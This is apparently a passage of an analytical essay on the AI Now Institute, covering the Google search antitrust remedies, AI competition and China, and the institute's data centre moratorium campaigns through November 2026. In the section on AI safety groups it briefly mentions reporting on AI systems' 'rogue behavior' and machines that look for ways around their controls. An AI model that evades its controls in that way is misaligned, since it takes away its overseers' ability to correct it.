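The Justice Department first proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its investments in rival AI companies. The second demand resembled the separation rule in the *Zero Trust* framework but applied to only one company, and AI Now cited it as a precedent. Anthropic, in which Google had invested, told the court that losing Google's support would help OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2025 the department dropped the second demand and asked instead for advance notice of new investments.

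In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises what he ordered instead:

- Google can keep paying to be the default search engine, but it cannot demand exclusivity, and its partners must be free to change the default every year.
- Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index, along with some data on how people use its search engine.
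- For five years it must also supply those competitors with search results and text advertisements.
- Developers of generative AI can qualify as competitors, and Google cannot use exclusive deals to promote its own AI products.

Kate Brennan, AI Now's associate director, said the ruling would allow Google to extend its search monopoly to AI. She argued that Google could still train its models on trillions of search queries, promote AI through dozens of popular products, and pay for it all with its search profits. She also accused the court of treating generative AI as a "magic solution" without examining Google's advantages in it.

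That is a little unfair to Mehta, who extended the remedies to AI because he feared that Google would use the same tactics again. But Brennan was right that the order left Google's main advantages in place. It did not stop Google from favouring its own AI model, Gemini, in its other products. The American Economic Liberties Project's *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta’s Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025) also criticised this omission. Writing for Google, by contrast, Mulholland (2025) argued in *Read our statement on today’s decision in the case involving Google Search* that AI had given people many more ways to find information and that competition was already intense.

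Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February. The department no longer seeks to force a sale of Chrome. It wants a wider ban on payments for default placement, and argues that Google could otherwise use its monopoly profits to suppress the threat from generative AI. Brennan had made a similar point about money, but so had others, and the department's brief does not list AI Now among the dozens of organisations and scholars that filed arguments in the appeal. Both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

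### Safety, scale and China

People who worry about catastrophic accidents may object to more competition in AI. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team could move faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams could raise the risk of disaster. The *Zero Trust* framework makes the opposite prediction for AI Now's rules. It blames the race on cloud companies rushing out unsafe products to protect their positions, and predicts that structural separation would slow it down.

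AI Now's rules could either slow or intensify the race to develop AI. Separation would stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from running AI developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing, and fairer access to cloud computing would help new companies join them. Requiring companies to prove their products safe would do more to slow the race, because a company gains less from rushing if it cannot release the result. Companies could still race to build more powerful models for internal use.

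A second objection is that large, integrated companies are efficient, and that separating their businesses could raise costs and slow development. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, credits much of the company's progress in AI to its "full stack" of chips, data centres, models and products. Anthropic's plea to the court is a related argument, because start-ups like it also benefit from the large companies' money.

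In the search case, scale did improve Google's results by giving it more user data, but it also kept rivals out. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Mehta ordered Google to share some of the benefits of scale but did not break up the company. If this works, it will weaken the case for separation in AI, where similar rules could require cloud companies to serve every developer on equal terms. But such rules need constant supervision, and Google is already disputing how to carry out Mehta's order. It has told the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than he intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

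The third objection is that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones. A photographer captured this argument in Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing. Khan replied to this kind of argument in a 2024 speech, citing Boeing's troubles to warn against protecting national champions from competition. The US government has also acted despite its rivalry with China. The first Trump administration sued Google, and the second is seeking a tougher remedy.

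Neither reply fully settles the question for AI. Changing how Google pays for search traffic is unlikely to delay its next model, but separating its AI developers from its data centres might. The best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind the best public American ones, so a short delay could matter. But Chinese developers got that close without any breakup of the American companies, so keeping those companies intact does not guarantee a lead.

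## Building power from below: workers, local governments and data centres, 2025–2026

By 2025 AI Now's leaders doubted that better policy proposals would be enough. That June, Kak told WIRED, in a passage AI Now reproduces on its website, that the organisation had been "quite focused" on government policy, but that such policies would fail unless people built power from below. That meant presenting AI as something "affecting people's material lives, not as this abstract tech thing over there".

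Recent events supported Kak's view. Khan had left the FTC, competition inquiries had led to little enforcement, and Republicans in Congress were trying to stop the states from regulating AI. On the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe, Kak also called evidence "kind of a trap", whereas AI Now had started out believing that measurement had to come first. She argued that companies kept saying AI was too new to regulate, although researchers had spent a decade documenting its harms.

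### The roadmap in *Artificial Power*

At the end of *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, the AI Now Institute set out a five-part roadmap:

1. Target the ways the AI industry works against ordinary people's interests.
2. Support worker organising, to protect the public and its institutions from companies that use AI to take control of them.
3. Enact the "zero-trust" agenda of bans and proof of safety before release, carried over from 2023.
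4. Connect AI researchers and policy experts with wider movements.
5. Promote innovation that serves the public, without AI at the centre.

The theory of change behind the list is roughly that few people will campaign about AI policy, but many will campaign about their electricity bills, wages or grocery prices. AI Now researches how AI affects these things and proposes rules. Unions, environmental groups and community groups, which have the members AI Now lacks, can take the proposals to city councils and state legislatures, where the industry should be easier to beat than in Washington. Each win is meant to limit what the companies can do and bring more people into the next campaign.

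AI Now thought most people did not yet realise that AI companies had reasons to act against them, partly because the best-known warnings were about extinction or "technically framed bias". Bias had been one of AI Now's main subjects in its early years.

The report named three issues to start with. One was anger at DOGE, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led in the Trump administration. AI Now hoped to work with federal workers' unions on this issue. Another was algorithmic pricing and wage-setting, which uses detailed personal data to decide what to charge each customer or pay each worker. The third, data centres, became by far the biggest campaign.

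### The first joint campaigns

AI Now was already working this way before it published the roadmap. It co-wrote a February 2025 report on surveillance prices and wages. In May it published a guide with Local Progress, a network of local elected officials who could put such ideas to a vote.

That month Kak testified to a House committee against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing the laws AI Now hoped to win there. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, but dozens of state attorneys general and many Republican governors had also opposed it, so AI Now can claim only a small share of the credit.

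Three weeks later, AI Now and its allies launched the People's AI Action Plan, one day before the White House released its own. AI Now presented it as a counterweight to a federal plan backed by industry. The allies publicly endorsed the plan together, but signing a joint statement requires little of an organisation. The data centre campaign is a better test of whether the partners could do anything together that they could not do alone.

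### A toolkit for stopping data centres

Data centres suited the strategy well because a town council, which cannot change how OpenAI trains a model, can refuse permission for the building where the model runs. Objections to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, pollution and noise are also easy to understand. AI Now pointed out that both free-market and progressive groups had criticised the tax breaks companies demanded, and that local campaigns had already led to pauses in construction in the Netherlands and Chile.

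*North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) turned this into a set of demands. Brennan and Finn published a draft in December 2025, and AI Now launched an expanded online version in April 2026. AI Now's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* explains why they wrote it. Local campaigns often reached a point where officials were ready to act, but organisers did not always know what to ask for, because existing rules were weak or written for one place.

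In training slides for Red Wine & Blue, a group that organises suburban women, the AI Now Institute (2026) listed the toolkit's options for restricting data centres, including outright bans, temporary moratoriums, special permits, noise limits, and restrictions on water and energy use. Each option comes with real examples, rated from very strong to weak. A council without the votes for a ban could pass a moratorium and use the time to write permanent limits.

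Tucson, Arizona, shows why a campaign might need several of these at once. After a public outcry, the city council rejected Project Blue, an Amazon Web Services data centre, and the city drafted an ordinance on large water users. The developer went ahead anyway.

AI Now did the writing, with much of the content coming from its partners. MediaJustice and Memphis Community Against Pollution, which is fighting Musk's xAI data centre in Memphis, ran a training event whose participants contributed tactics and experience. The Climate Justice Alliance did significant work on the federal recommendations. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, advised on the state and local ones.

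The partners also shared the toolkit with people AI Now could not easily reach. Local Progress (2026) adapted it into a memo for its members, and the consumer group Public Citizen recommended it to readers. AI Now's Alli Finn had testified to a Philadelphia council committee in October 2025, before the draft came out. By August 2026 AI Now was co-hosting a workshop, *You Passed a Data Center Moratorium; Now What?!* (2026), for places that had already passed a moratorium.

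### New York and the November votes

The campaign's most public event was the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now and More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers working people, held at Webster Hall in New York on 19 October 2026. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the queue went round the block and the crowd booed a video of technology executives. Khan and the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, both spoke. The actress Ilana Glazer asked Mamdani whether he would press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act, and he answered "yes".

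New York already had a moratorium under an executive order Hochul issued in July, which paused new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts until the state completes a review. The bill would lower that threshold to 20 megawatts and impose renewable energy and labour standards on data centres above 5 megawatts. A law would also be harder for a later governor to cancel than an executive order.

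Mamdani's answer was a useful endorsement, but the mayor has no vote on state law, and the legislature had passed the bill months earlier. Reporting from a rally, Dalban (2026) wrote in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to the governor on 2 December.

Two weeks after the assembly, voters across the country decided on data centre measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and found that voters favoured restrictions in all but one. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved complete bans, and four others banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Huq, in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond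 the Local*, used a wider count, in which voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 votes across about 13 states.

Opposition was probably already strong in the places that held such votes, but national opinion moved the same way. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans supported data centre construction and 42 per cent opposed it, according to a poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026) reports that three-quarters were opposed by August 2026.

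### AI Now's share of the credit

Others started this movement, and AI Now does not claim otherwise. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, called for a statewide moratorium in October 2024, eight months before *Artificial Power*, and campaigners in Memphis were also fighting xAI that year. By December 2025, when the draft toolkit appeared, grassroots opposition in Indiana had already led to the rejection or withdrawal of at least 13 data centres. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) traced the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers.

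Other groups were also prominent in New York. When campaigners protested in October that the state's review covered only the electricity grid, not bills, pollution or water, readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026) named eleven organisations, including Food & Water Watch and Citizen Action of New York. The list did not include AI Now, though it ended with "and more". In Seattle, the city council voted 9 to 0 for a moratorium, which Common Dreams credited to a network of local activists.

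AI Now deserves more credit for its judgement. It chose data centres as a priority when the public was still divided, and it saw that scattered local campaigns would need common demands. Several national groups then used its work. It is less clear whether the toolkit changed any outcome. The best evidence would be an ordinance or ballot measure that copied its recommendations, but none is on record. Opposition to data centres rose by more than 30 percentage points in a year, so many of these measures would probably have passed without the toolkit.

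### From local bans to national power

Even a successful ban may not weaken Big Tech. If moratoriums make data centres scarcer, the companies that already own them can charge more, and start-ups that rent computing power will be hurt first. Developers can also move to the next county. Brennan and Finn recognised this and wanted protections broad enough to prevent it, but they had less of an answer to the problem of scarcity. A nationwide pause would stop developers from building elsewhere in the United States, but it would make existing data centres even more valuable.

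Companies that have committed trillions of dollars to construction need somewhere to build, and delays cost them money. This gives communities bargaining power they did not have over software. It is not yet clear whether they can use it to win more than the pause. Huq, a law professor, argued that the opposition has to go beyond local votes. Turner Lee and West, who are less sympathetic to the opposition, stressed the need to hold the companies accountable in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

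AI Now still works on national policy. In June 2026 Sarah Myers West testified to the Senate Banking Committee, and Katie Wells, a senior fellow who studies apps that hire nurses as independent contractors, testified to a House subcommittee on protecting workers. In August, after Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children, Kak said that fines after the fact were not enough. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), she called for rules that "go to the root cause of the business model". The local campaigns are meant to build political pressure for such rules, but Congress has not yet passed any.

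### Unions that want the construction work

Worker organising is the second item on AI Now's roadmap, but some of the largest unions disagree with its main campaign. At a convention of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, the head of its Massachusetts branch and other leaders opposed the national data centre moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* reported that the electrical workers' union has warned that bans "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs".

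*Artificial Power* argues that companies exaggerate the number of jobs data centres create by counting short-term construction work together with permanent posts. This is a fair point to put to a town considering a tax break, but it will not persuade an electrician, because construction workers make a living by moving from one temporary job to the next, and a building boom gives them years of work.

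Other unions have sided with AI Now. The AAUP, which represents university teachers, supports the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium and rejects what it calls a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight. But university teachers do not build data centres, so they have much less to lose by supporting it. Union members also spoke in favour of the Seattle moratorium.

The toolkit's contributors reflect this division. AI Now lists environmental groups, subsidy experts and a workers' centre in Missouri, but no trade union. New York's bill is one possible compromise, since it would impose labour standards on the data centres it still allows. That could win over unions that mainly want better jobs, but probably not those that want as many projects as possible.

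### The distance from AI safety groups

AI Now and people who fear an AI catastrophe both want tighter control of the same companies, but AI Now has distanced itself from them. AI Now's *Press* page summarises a WIRED article of November 2026 in which Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. Two weeks earlier, in a New York Times article on AI systems' "rogue behavior", AI Now research scientist Boyan Milanov blamed companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice.

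Khlaaf wrote a 2025 report on the dangers that weakened safety standards pose to national security, and in July 2026 AI Now published research on the risks of using AI agents for cyber defence. They take safety seriously, but object to treating AI as a mysterious new force when ordinary engineering failures, for which the companies are responsible, could explain its behaviour.

Many safety researchers think ordinary engineering will not be enough. In September, Franzen (2026) described several of their warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, though he disagreed with them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

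Khlaaf has a point, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and there is no record of past failures to check it against. But engineers developed the established methods mostly for machines that do not look for ways around their controls, and a lack of precedent does not make a risk small. AI Now's own principles also count against her, because since 2023 it has wanted the burden of proof to fall on companies. Applied consistently, that rule would require companies to rule out a catastrophe, rather than requiring critics to demonstrate one first.

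The two camps disagree more sharply about whether AI companies should cooperate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and governments to work together to "pace" the most advanced AI. Some in the industry want an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can agree to slow down. At the People's AI Assembly, Khan replied that companies do not need an exemption "to make sure your products are not hacking other governments".

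She is right that any company can make its own product safer. But a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break the law. A government rule that applied to all of them would solve the problem without letting the companies write the terms. Both camps could support such a rule, and AI Now's proposal to require proof of safety before release is already close to it.

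Politicians have drawn the distinction less carefully. In September Mamdani called the warnings about AI "incredibly alarming", according to Edwards's *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (2026), and a month later he headlined AI Now's event.

### Was AI Now wrong about profit and usefulness?

Some of the factual claims about the technology in *Artificial Power* now look wrong. The AI Now Institute said that no profit-making uses were "even on the horizon". That looked wrong within about a year, when Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, though it made a loss in the third.

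Profit came much sooner than AI Now expected, but one good quarter does not prove that the industry will earn back what it has spent, and AI Now's warning of a bubble could still come true. The third-quarter loss is consistent with another of AI Now's claims, that Big Tech would profit from the data centre boom even if AI disappointed investors.

The report also called AI's benefits "overstated and underproven, from cancer cures to hypothetical economic growth". In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per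 cent less common, though the difference could have been due to chance.

Finding more cancers is a substantial benefit, though it is not a cure and the trial did not show that fewer women died. The benefit was measured in the kind of rigorous trial that AI Now used to ask for. The trial tested specialised software for reading mammograms, which needs far less computing power than a large chatbot. AI Now could therefore cite it as an example of useful innovation that does not depend on ever-larger data centres, but the institute's broad statement about "AI" did not make this distinction.

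Some of the report's evidence was already old in 2025. The report called false answers from language models an "intractable" problem, citing a 2018 paper on machine translation, and cited a 2022 paper for the claim that AI often fails at basic tasks. Both papers came out before ChatGPT, so neither can show how well models worked in 2025 or 2026.

AI Now anticipated this kind of objection, writing that its argument about power holds "whether or not the technology even works well". This is correct, and if anything understated, because who controls AI matters more as it becomes more useful. A hospital can switch off a tool that does not work, but it will accept a supplier's terms for one that catches more cancers.

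However, much of the report's argument depends on AI disappointing people. The report argues that data centres are a bad deal because their harms are documented and their benefits speculative, and it calls for "rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI". If the benefits are real, AI Now has to explain why people should give them up or how they could keep them under different owners. On *Computer Says Maybe*, West said that AI might play a part in the world she wanted to build, but a "quite marginal" one. That position will be hard to defend to people who have come to rely on AI.
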